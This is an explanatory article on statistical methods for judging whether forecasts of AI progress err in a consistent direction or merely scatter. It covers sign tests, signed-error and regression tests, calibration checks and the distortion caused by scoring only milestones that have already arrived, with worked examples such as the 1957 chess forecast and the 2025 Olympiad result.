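# Testing whether AI forecast errors are directionally biased or merely noisy

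## What separates a biased record of AI forecasts from a noisy one?

A record of AI forecasts is biased if its misses lean in one direction, and noisy if they only scatter. Since the 1950s, people in the field have put dates, values or probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and many of these forecasts missed. Expert surveys, public forecasting sites and organised tournaments have since made it possible to score forecasts, each with a question, stated criteria and eventually an outcome.

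It is easy to find AI forecasts that missed in either direction. In 1957, AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage from their lecture, which appeared in a journal in early 1958. Most people consider the forecast fulfilled in May 1997, about thirty years late. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's computer of that name beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 that month, becoming the first machine to defeat a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls.

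The other miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best pre-university mathematicians. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people when an AI system would win gold there. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and some were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. That month, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded it, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Other systems have also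 reached gold-medal scores. An OpenAI model scored 35 the same month, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded it, not the Olympiad. A year later, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

As it stands, a list of such misses proves very little. Even an unbiased forecaster will be early on some questions and late on others, so anyone can pick out the misses that support their view. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bias, Information, Noise* that bias is systematic, so one can in principle find its direction and size, while nobody can anticipate the direction of noise. They argue that telling the two apart is difficult and perhaps impossible for a single event, and becomes possible only with forecasts of many events.

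A forecasting record also depends on who decides what counts as a miss. In an e-mail exchange with the philosopher Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his chess predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. They can be defended on where computing was heading, but not on the date. Scoring must therefore rest on resolved items, meaning forecast questions whose outcomes scorers can establish under the stated criteria.

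### Signs, averages and the error identity

An overprediction is a forecast of more progress than occurred, or of an earlier date than the actual one. An underprediction is a forecast of less progress or a later date. Errors are positive for underpredictions and negative for overpredictions. For a date, the error is the forecast year minus the actual year, so the chess forecast has an error of about −30 years. For a test score, or anything else that rises with progress, the error is the actual value minus the forecast value.

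An average error has no meaning unless "yes" points in the same direction on every question. Someone who gives 2.3% to "an AI wins gold by July 2025" gives 97.7% to "no AI wins gold by July 2025", so the same mistake makes the forecast too low in one wording and too high in the other. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) adjusted geopolitical questions so that "yes" always stood for a change from the status quo.

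With signs in place, bias is the average signed error of a set of forecasts, and a real bias does not shrink towards zero as the set grows. Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average, with no preferred direction. A common measure of accuracy, the mean squared error, combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

To see why, write each error *e* as the bias *b* plus a remainder, *e* − *b*. Its square is *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)². Now average over all the items. The middle term vanishes, because the remainders average to zero by construction, and that leaves the squared bias plus the average squared remainder, which is the variance. (The identity is exact when the variance divides by the number of items, and not by one less, as many textbooks do.)

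Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, put dates on the same five milestones. Anna's errors are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 years, where a positive error means her date was too late. Her bias is the average, 3 years, and the variance around it is only 0.4, so her mean squared error is 9 + 0.4 = 9.4. Ben's errors are −6, 5, −1, 4 and −2. They sum to zero, so he has no bias on these items, and his mean squared error of 16.4 is all variance. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of 3.1 years for Anna and 4.0 for Ben. Anna is the more accurate forecaster despite her bias, so "biased" does not mean "bad" here, though people often use the words interchangeably.

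We can learn more from five items about Anna's bias than about Ben's, though. If a sixth milestone gave Ben an error of +6 years, his average error would rise from 0 to one year. The noisier a record is, the more resolved items we need to judge whether it is biased.

The choice of which forecasts to pool can also hide a bias. The forecasters who underpredicted AI's performance at the Olympiad overpredicted climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Scoring the AI and climate forecasts together on a common scale would partly cancel the two biases, and the remaining error would look like noise. The same could happen in a pool of only AI forecasts if it mixed years of overprediction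 with years of underprediction.

### Scoring probabilities

Many AI forecasts are probabilities, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but they don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign of the error. A forecaster who gave 97.7% to something that never happened would also score about 0.95.

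The same identity holds for the Brier score because it is a mean squared error. A coin game from the 2021 paper by Satopää and colleagues illustrates the parts. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The scores below follow from this set-up by arithmetic.

- With nothing to go on, the right answer is 0.25 every round, which scores 0.1875.
- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36 every round. That is 0.11 too high, and the score rises by 0.11², to about 0.20.
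- A forecaster who sees some unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first of the two, says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. These forecasts average exactly 0.25, so they have no bias. They score 0.25, worse than the biased ones.
- A forecaster who really does see the first toss also says 0.5 or 0, and scores 0.125.

The last two people give the same mix of answers. Only a comparison with the outcomes can tell which of them knew something.

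Even the forecaster who saw the first toss has scattered errors, because the second toss is still to come. Satopää and colleagues use "noise" only for variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and treat missing information as a separate component. Here the word covers all the scatter of the errors, including scatter from things that nobody could have known at the time, so a noisy record does not prove poor judgement. Disagreement between forecasters may also reflect something other than poor judgement. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, compared two ways of combining forecasts, using predictions of political events and guesses of people's weight from photographs. On both sets of data, methods that treated disagreement as a sign of different information did better than methods that treated it as measurement error.

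### Shifted distributions and narrow ones

A careful forecaster spreads probabilities over all possible dates or values, and this set of probabilities is called a forecast distribution. The percentile position is where the outcome fell in that distribution, from 0 to 1. We orient it to match the sign of the errors, so a high value always means underprediction. An event that arrives before nearly all the dates the forecaster took seriously has a position close to 1. If we read the 2.3% as the superforecasters' probability of gold by July 2025, the Olympiad outcome sits at about 0.98 in their distribution and about 0.91 in the experts'. The chess forecast has no percentile position because Simon and Newell named a deadline without attaching probabilities to it.

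A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. When a calibrated forecaster gives whole distributions, the percentile positions of the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth above 0.9 and a tenth below 0.1. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore see an outcome as far into the early tail as the Olympiad's about once in 43 questions. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions when the Forecasting Research Institute scored it. The Olympiad miss alone is thus compatible with good forecasting, and it is evidence of bias only when combined with other AI questions that missed in the same direction.

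A forecast distribution can fail by sitting in the wrong place, by being too narrow, or by both at once. Overconfidence is the name for distributions that are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them too often, on either side. Suppose that milestones arrive with a standard deviation of four years around the best available forecast, and that each forecaster states an 80% interval from a bell-shaped distribution. Some arithmetic with the normal curve then gives the following (percentages rounded):

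| Forecast distribution | Event earlier than the interval | Inside it | Later than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, right width | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Centred three years too late | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| Right place, half the right width | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Three years too late and half the width | 54% | 37% | 8% |

The forecaster whose range has the right centre but half the right width misses 52% of the time, compared with 32% for the one who is three years late. But the first forecaster's misses fall equally on both sides, and moving the range earlier or later would not reduce them. A reader who hears only about the early arrivals, which make up 26% of cases where the forecaster had allowed for 10%, will wrongly conclude that this forecaster underpredicts. A reader who hears only about the late arrivals will conclude the reverse. Only a shift has a direction, and it shows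 up as an imbalance between early and late misses, which the total number of misses does not measure.

For yes-or-no questions, one can plot how often events happened against the probabilities forecasters gave them. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In simulations by Satopää and colleagues, bias moved the points up or down, while noise rotated them by making the forecasts too extreme or not extreme enough.

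### What a user can do about each

Suppose Anna and Ben both forecast 2035 for a new milestone. Anna's dates have been three years too late on average, so her forecast can be corrected to 2032. If that bias persists, the correction reduces her mean squared error from 9.4 to 0.4. Ben's forecasts can't be improved this way, because moving his dates by three years in either direction would raise his mean squared error from 16.4 to 25.4. With only Ben's forecast to use, the best option is to keep 2035 and allow at least five years on either side for 80% coverage.

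One can also average more forecasters like Ben. With ten who are as noisy as he is and whose errors are independent, the mean squared error falls to 1.64. Averaging ten forecasters like Anna still leaves it at 9.04, because averaging doesn't reduce an error they all share. This fits the tournament evidence. Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. It is sensible to remove the bias before combining forecasts, as the 2015 paper by Satopää and colleagues describes.

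Averaging works best when forecasters' errors are independent, but AI forecasters read the same papers and react to the same product launches, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the errors of any two Bens correlate at 0.5, the average of ten Bens has a mean squared error of 9.02, about the same as the ten Annas, and adding more Bens can't bring it below 8.2. On any one question, a shared error is indistinguishable from a bias because everyone misses in the same direction. Fifty forecasters who all missed the Olympiad result may therefore provide little more evidence of bias than one forecaster would.

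Correcting a bias improves later forecasts only if the bias lasts. Someone who learned from the chess forecast to add thirty years to every AI date would have done worse on the Olympiad than the forecasters of 2022, who already put most of their probability on dates that were too late.

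## Which statistical tests can tell bias from noise?

Even an unbiased forecaster's errors will rarely balance perfectly, just as ten tosses of a fair coin give something other than five heads about three times in four. Statistical tests compare the forecaster's actual record with the records that chance alone would produce. The result is usually a p-value, the probability that an unbiased forecaster would produce a record at least as extreme. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of bias, and so accept that about one unbiased forecaster in twenty will be wrongly judged biased.

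### The sign test

The simplest test uses only the direction of each miss. Leave out any exact hits and count the underpredictions. If the forecaster has no lean, each miss is equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of *k* underpredictions among *n* misses is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose nine of ten milestones arrived before the dates a forecaster gave. The chance of nine or ten misses on that side is (10 + 1)/1024, or about 0.011. Nobody named the direction in advance, and nine or ten misses on the other side would have been just as striking, so we double this to get a two-sided p-value of 0.021. For eight of ten, the p-value is 0.109. One milestone can therefore decide whether a short record counts as biased.

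Short records also give the test very little power, which is the probability of detecting a bias that really exists. Suppose that in the long run a share *q* of a forecaster's misses are underpredictions. To detect this lean 80% of the time, we need roughly

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5)]²

independent items. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.) A 60:40 lean takes about 194 items, a 70:30 lean about 47, and an 80:20 lean about 20. With only ten items, the test would catch the 80:20 lean 38% of the time and the 60:40 lean less than 5% of the time. So when someone finds "no significant bias" in ten forecasts, we have learned almost nothing about whether a moderate bias exists. And these numbers assume that no two misses share a cause.

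The sign test ignores the size of the misses. A forecaster who predicts nine milestones a month too late and a tenth ten years too early will fail the test for underpredicting progress, although the one large miss matters far more.

The sign test also doesn't work on probabilities. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten developments a 10% chance and one happens, counting the nine non-events as overpredictions, because 10% is above zero, gives a p-value of 0.021, which wrongly suggests bias. The test is meant for single best guesses, specifically medians, which are values the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

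### The average signed error

The average signed error does take account of size. To test whether it differs from zero, divide it by its standard error:

*t* = average error / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the errors. Anna, the invented forecaster whose dates were 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 years too late, has an average error of 3 years and a standard error of 0.32, which gives a *t* of 9.5 and a p-value of about 0.0007. The sign test could not detect her bias at the 5% level, because even five errors in the same direction out of five give a p-value of only 0.0625. Ben's errors of −6, 5, −1, 4 and −2 years average zero, but their standard error is 2.0 years. The 95% interval for his bias runs from −5.6 to +5.6 years, so his bias could be larger than Anna's.

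The *t* test works best when errors are distributed symmetrically, but errors in forecast dates usually aren't. A milestone forecast to be ten years away can arrive at most ten years early, but it could be fifty years late.

A common model for such waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Its mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, the mean is 16.5 years. Now consider a forecaster who knows this distribution exactly and states its median. Half of the milestones arrive before the ten years are up and half after, which is what a median promises. But the late ones are late by more years, so the average signed error tends towards −6.5 years, and the forecaster appears to overpredict AI progress. More data will only make the false result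 look more certain.

If the forecaster stated the mean instead, the average error would be zero, but 69% of the milestones would arrive before the stated date, and the forecaster would eventually fail the sign test for underprediction. An evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of number the forecaster was giving before running either test.

According to *Are analysts loss functions asymmetric*, earlier research explained the apparent bias in stock analysts' earnings forecasts as a result of analysts trying to minimise their average absolute error. An analyst who does this will forecast the median, which can look like bias if the distribution of earnings is skewed.

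For dates, the remedy is to use signs or to average the logarithm of a ratio:

log error = ln(forecast wait / actual wait)

Suppose three milestones, each forecast to take 10 years, arrive after 5, 10 and 20 years. The ordinary errors are +5, 0 and −10 years, which average −1.7. The log errors are +0.69, 0 and −0.69, which average zero because taking half as long as forecast and taking twice as long count equally. The 1957 chess forecast, which allowed ten years for something that took about forty, has a log error of −1.39. Both averages require an actual date for every milestone, so they leave out those still pending, which introduces a separate distortion.

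### Percentile positions

When forecasters give whole distributions, we no longer have to choose between medians and means. If a forecaster is calibrated, the share of the forecast distribution that lies below each outcome is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across forecasts. These values cluster near 1 when the forecaster underpredicts, near 0 when it overpredicts, and at both ends when it is overconfident.

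The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how far a set of positions is from uniform. For every value *u* between 0 and 1, take the share of positions at or below *u*. Under calibration this share should be close to *u* itself. The test statistic is the largest gap:

*D* = max |share of positions at or below *u* − *u*|

With ten items, a *D* above 0.41 gives a p-value below 0.05. With many items, the threshold is about 1.36/√*n*, which is 0.14 for a hundred items.

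Consider two invented records of ten positions each:

- Clara: 0.35, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99
- David: 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99

Clara underpredicts. Only one of her ten positions is below 0.52, where a calibrated forecaster would have about five, so her *D* is 0.42 and she narrowly fails the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. David is severely overconfident, but his *D* is only 0.38 and he passes, because the test is not very sensitive at the ends of the range, where overconfidence shows. Counting the outcomes outside his 80% intervals works much better. Eight fall outside when we should expect two, and a calibrated forecaster would have eight or more in fewer than one in 10,000 records.

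The test also doesn't isolate directional bias, because a large *D* can come from a shift, overconfidence, or distributions that are too wide. To look for a shift, it's better to test the average position, which should be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.289/√*n*. Clara's average is 0.757 (p = 0.005), and David's is exactly 0.5.

Neither version can see opposite biases in a pool. Suppose that on software questions the share of positions at or below *u* is *u*², which puts three quarters of them above 0.5. On robotics questions the share is 2*u* − *u*², the mirror image. An equal mixture has a share of

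½*u*² + ½(2*u* − *u*²) = *u*

which is perfectly uniform. The pooled forecaster would pass with a million questions, despite being badly biased on every one of them.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to AI forecasts from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. The forecasts appeared unbiased when pooled, but not when separated by category. Splitting forecasts into more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, even a calibrated forecaster has a 19% chance of failing in at least one, so analysts should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes.

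### Comparing the number of events with the number expected

Yes-or-no forecasts have no percentile positions. For these, we can add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. If a forecaster gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

expected number = Σ*p*ᵢ  and  variance = Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The number of independent events that happen follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which generalises the coin-toss distribution to coins with different chances of heads. A computer can calculate this distribution exactly by adding one event at a time.

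Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 10% chance of happening in a given year, six a 30% chance and four a 60% chance. The expected number is 1 + 1.8 + 2.4 = 5.2. If nine happen, the evidence of underprediction is weaker than it looks, because a calibrated forecaster would see nine or more about 3.4% of the time, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. If ten happen, the p-value drops to about 0.02.

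This test also handles pending milestones well, because a milestone that hasn't happened by the deadline counts as zero. It only works if every "yes" means more progress. A terrible forecaster can still pass it. If ten events forecast at 90% all fail to happen and ten forecast at 10% all happen, the expected and actual numbers are both ten.

Overconfidence can also look like a directional bias here. In the earlier example, waiting times have a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, so 24% of milestones arrive within five years. A forecaster who has the median right but uses a sigma of 0.5 gives each milestone only an 8% chance of arriving by then. With twenty milestones, this forecaster expects 1.7 arrivals by year five, and about 4.9 occur. By year twenty the error reverses, because the forecaster gives each milestone a 92% chance of having arrived and only 76% have. An early check therefore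 finds underprediction and a late check finds overprediction, although the only fault in the forecasts is that they are too narrow. This matters for any survey scored long before most of its median dates.

In practice, the probabilities themselves can be hard to recover. Levermore (2023) examined a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and scored the answers at 5.5 years. What probability should we read off if the 10% point is at three years and the 50% point at ten? For the Brier scores, Levermore rounded such answers down to 10% and acknowledged that this made the researchers look more conservative than they were. A straight line between the two points gives 24%. Over twenty such tasks, rounding down would lower the expected number from 4.9 to 2, enough to create an apparent underprediction by itself. (For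 the expected number, Levermore instead estimated the probabilities by eye.)

### Shifting all the dates

A more direct approach is to change the forecasts and see whether they get better. Multiply every forecast waiting time by the same factor *k* and calculate the score again. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that a forecaster gave to arrival within *t* years, the shifted probability is

*F*ₖ(*t*) = *F*(*t* / *k*)

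A *k* above 1 moves every date later, and one below 1 moves them all earlier. If the score is clearly best at some *k* below 1, the forecaster was underpredicting.

Take twenty milestones, each with a forecast median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, and suppose ten of them have happened by year five. The Brier scores are then:

| Change to the forecast waiting times | Brier score at year five |
|---|---|
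| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.32 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.25 |
| Divided by 3 | 0.27 |

The best factor is one half, because half of these milestones arrived within five years. The shift test therefore gives an estimate of the bias that is easy to understand and use, which here means halving this person's waiting times.

Levermore compared the researchers' forecasts with four altered versions, with all times lengthened or shortened by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. The test is sensible, but the rounding makes it coarser. For a task given a 10% chance by five years and 50% by ten, the stated forecast and all four altered versions round to 10% at 5.5 years, since Levermore rounded lower values up to 10%. Such a task can't affect the comparison, and 13 of the 32 tasks had those two dates.

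One of the versions has to score best, so a best factor other than 1 isn't yet evidence of bias. To find out how much of the improvement is luck, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the list of milestones, with repeats allowed, and checking how much the best factor changes from sample to sample. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 such samples to compare language models' Brier scores on questions about news events.

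The shift test shares two weaknesses with the count test. Overconfidence can look like a shift when all items come due early, and a single factor will not detect the bias of a forecaster who is too early in one field and too late in another.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Some forecasters are biased in a way that depends on what they forecast. They may expect too little of systems on hard tests, for instance, and too much on easy ones. Economists have a standard test that can reveal this, set out by Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. Plot each outcome against its forecast and fit a straight line:

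outcome = α + β × forecast + remainder

If the forecasts were perfect, all points would lie on the diagonal, where the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. The test checks whether the data are compatible with both values at once. If they aren't, Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend testing the average error and the slope separately.

Imagine forecasts of 20, 40, 60 and 80% on four AI tests, and actual scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The fitted line is 30 + 0.5 × forecast, and the average error is +5 points, an underprediction. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into three parts:

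mean squared error = bias² + (1 − β)² × variance of forecasts + remaining variance

Here the total error is 25 + 125 + 0 = 150. Most of it, 125, comes from the slope, because this forecaster exaggerates the differences between the tests. If the same pattern continues, replacing each forecast with 30 + 0.5 × forecast will remove both kinds of error.

The average error, not the intercept, measures directional bias. If all four actual scores had been 5 points lower, the average error would have been zero, but the intercept would have been 25.

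Noise can also cause a rejection. Suppose that each forecast equals the true outcome plus a random error, and that these errors vary as much as the outcomes do. These forecasts have no bias, but the expected slope is 0.5 instead of 1, since an extreme forecast is often extreme by chance. With enough data, the joint test will reject them. Anyone who reports that AI forecasts "failed a Mincer-Zarnowitz test" should therefore also report the average error.

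When Mincer and Zarnowitz applied their method to business forecasts from 1953 to 1963, most failed the joint test, largely because of bias. One set of forecasts for US gross national product averaged $447 billion a year, when the actual average was $458 billion. Scatter accounted for 55% of that set's mean squared error, bias for 39% and the slope for 5%.

*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the same joint test to quarterly surveys of US forecasters since 1968. Inflation forecasts did very badly and tended strongly to be too low, while forecasts of several other variables did much better. A result for one variable may therefore not hold for others, even within the same surveys.

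The regression needs enough forecasts to estimate a line, and those forecasts must differ from each other. For dates, the logarithms of the waiting times work better, for the reasons given above. For yes-or-no questions, Open Philanthropy used a version that relates outcomes to the logarithm of the forecast odds. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities were too extreme.

### The Bias-Information-Noise model

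All the tests so far can work with one forecast per question. When many people answer the same questions, we can also separate useless variation in their forecasts from variation that reflects knowledge. The Bias-Information-Noise model of Satopää and colleagues does this for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose that every event depends on the sum of all relevant signals, past and future. Call this sum *Z*\*. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if *Z*\* is above zero. A forecaster doesn't see *Z*\* but has some reading of the situation, *Z*. The model describes the relation between them with three quantities:

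- Bias is the mean of *Z* minus the mean of *Z*\*.
- Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*, a measure of how far they move together. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the variance of *Z* minus that covariance, which leaves the variation that has nothing to do with the outcome.

The forecaster then states the probability

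*p* = Φ(*Z* / √(1 − information))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Forecasters who knew their own bias and noise would correct for them, and the stated probabilities would no longer reveal either. The model therefore has to assume that they don't know.

If 20% of events happen, the mean of *Z*\* is −0.84. A forecaster with no information, no noise and a bias of 0.5 always forecasts Φ(−0.34), or 37%. If the forecaster instead has no bias but has noise with a variance of 1, the forecasts vary widely and average 28%, which is still well above 20%. On the probability scale, noise pulls the average towards 50%, because there's more room for error above 20% than below it. The count test would therefore show that this second forecaster expects too many events, while the Bias-Information-Noise model would show no bias. Both results are correct under their own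 definitions of bias, but the two methods can't be used interchangeably.

The model's advantage is that it shows which fault matters most. In the geopolitical tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied, eliminating noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by roughly 50% and eliminating bias would have cut them by roughly 25%, while better information would have accounted for the rest. These shares depend on the order of removal, so the calculation averages over all six orders.

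But the model needs a lot of data. Each comparison used 87 to 191 questions, with a median of 52 to 116 people per group answering each one. In simulations with 10 to 200 questions, adding questions steadily made the estimates more precise. The 2022 tournament has only 38 resolved questions, far fewer than any of those comparisons used, and many of them weren't about AI.

The model also assumes that people within a group are interchangeable and that questions are independent. The second assumption was reasonable for a tournament that covered bond yields, Arctic ice and the Syrian civil war. Satopää and colleagues checked it and found an average correlation of 0.12 between people's predictions on different events. Questions about AI progress would probably fit the assumption less well, since one good new AI model can settle several of them.

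The model treats overconfidence as noise, so a low bias estimate doesn't mean that forecasts were calibrated. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term may include systematic effects that the model leaves out. If forecasters were too early on half of the questions and too late on the other half for a reason we could have identified, the model would count some of that error as noise.

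Turtel and colleagues applied the statistical model to versions of one language model that they had trained with different scoring rules. Two versions had almost the same Brier score, 0.165, but in the estimates one version's score was attributed mainly to more information and the other's to less noise. Turtel and colleagues warn that these components are estimated, not observed, and for some versions the estimates changed depending on how repeated answers were combined. This happened even with 965 questions, far more than any record of resolved AI forecasts is likely to contain soon.

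### Biases that forecasters choose

Even a bias that passes every statistical hurdle need not be a mistake. Suppose a team must prepare for an AI milestone, and each year of being caught unprepared costs it three times as much as each year of preparing too soon. If *T* is the arrival time, the cheapest date to plan for is the date *d* at which

3 × P(*T* < *d*) = 1 × P(*T* > *d*)

so there should be a 25% chance that the milestone arrives earlier. With a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, that date is 5.1 years away. If the team publishes it as "our forecast", three quarters of such milestones will arrive later than forecast. A sign test with about 29 items would probably detect this as overprediction, and the team would be right not to change anything.

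The general point is well established in economics. Timmermann and Patton, in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, show that the standard properties of a good forecast, including the absence of bias, can all fail to hold when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* adds that the best amount of bias generally changes over time. If the team in the example became more certain and sigma fell to 0.5, the best date would move from 5.1 to 7.1 years with no change in the median. Someone who had learned to add five years to the team's dates would then add two too many.

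Patton and Timmermann propose tests for telling a deliberate shift from an honest error when the forecaster's loss function is unknown, but these require assumptions about how the outcomes arise, which are hard to defend for AI milestones. It's easier to ask forecasters for whole distributions and reward accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score, under which they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

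Even this doesn't always work. In the geopolitical tournament, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams about ten days before questions closed, as their average forecasts fell below the true rate of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were trying to win. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% scores slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, and with enough luck may finish first.

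### Choosing a test

Analysts should choose a test that suits the data before they see the results. Seven independent tests on an unbiased record would have a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The seven tests here overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but reporting only the most striking result would still be misleading.

| Test | Data needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
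| Sign test | Median forecasts and the direction of each miss | Size of the misses; weak leans in short records |
| Average signed error | Forecast and actual values, with logarithms for waiting times | Skewed outcomes, which can create a false bias |
| Percentile positions | Whole forecast distributions | Opposite biases that cancel in a pool |
| Count test | A probability for every event by a fixed date | Wrong probabilities that add up to the right total; overconfidence that looks like a shift |
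| Shift test | Probabilities over time for each milestone | Biases that differ between fields; overconfidence when scoring comes early |
| Regression of outcomes on forecasts | Many varied numerical forecasts with outcomes | Noise that lowers the slope and causes a rejection without bias |
| Bias-Information-Noise model | Around a hundred yes-or-no questions, with dozens of forecasters on each | Systematic errors that the model counts as noise |

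## Which predictions get scored, and how does that distort the result?

Statistical tests use only the forecasts that were scored, which are rarely a fair sample of the forecasts people made. Evaluators usually leave out milestones that are still pending, so they discard the evidence that those milestones didn't come early.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a median waiting time of 10 years, and is right about all of them. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which a milestone that is still pending has the same chance of arriving every year. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then

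P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

After five years this comes to 0.29, so about 29 milestones have arrived. All of them came before their median dates, because none of those dates has passed yet. A sign test gives a p-value of about one in 270 million, and every percentile position lies between 0.71 and 1. The forecaster seems to underpredict badly, although the forecasts are perfect.

Waiting longer helps, but slowly:

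| Years since the forecasts | Milestones arrived | Share that came before the median date | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 100% | +7.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | +5.6 |
| 20 | 75 | 67% | +2.2 |
| 30 | 88 | 57% | −0.1 |
| 50 | 97 | 52% | −2.8 |

(The average error ends up negative because waiting times are skewed: the mean wait is 14.4 years.)

A forecaster who overpredicts can look like one who underpredicts. If the true median were 20 years instead of the forecaster's 10, about 16 milestones would arrive in the first five years, all before the forecaster's dates. The only sign of the mistake would be that the forecast implied 29 arrivals by then, which we can't see from a list of arrivals.

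### The surprisingly-early bias

Lehmann (2025) named and measured this distortion in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. The surprisingly-early bias is the false impression that events arrive early, created by scoring those that have happened and leaving out those still pending. It affects events that can happen at any time, such as technological milestones or earthquakes, but not scheduled events such as elections.

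Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but usually can't resolve as no until then. Anyone who collects the resolved questions in 2027 will therefore get some of the yeses and few, if any, of the noes.

Lehmann's simulation has 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each event at every point in time. Each event has a randomly chosen deadline, and the forecaster states the probability that it will happen by then. Lehmann scores the forecasts at ten moments, the last after every deadline has passed. At the first nine, events happen more often than the forecasts imply, so the perfect forecaster's probabilities appear too low. The forecasts match the frequencies only at the tenth.

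The remedy is to keep only forecasts whose scheduled resolution date has passed. Suppose 100 milestones from the earlier example have a five-year deadline, for which the correct forecast is 29%, and another 100 have a ten-year deadline, for which it is 50%. After five years, the first group has 29 yeses and 71 noes, and the second has 29 yeses and no noes. Across the 129 resolved questions, the average forecast is 34%, but 45% of the events happened. If we drop the second group, both numbers are 29%.

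The filter selects questions by their scheduled date, regardless of whether the outcome is known. It discards 29 questions whose answers we already have, because keeping them causes the bias.

Lehmann tested this on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of these questions had a deadline after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including the 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). The direction was certain in advance, because all 35 events had happened, so the useful result is the size. It is small because these questions make up only 1.7% of the sample, and most Metaculus questions have short deadlines. For AI milestones that may be decades away, the share of pending items is much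 larger. (Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record.)

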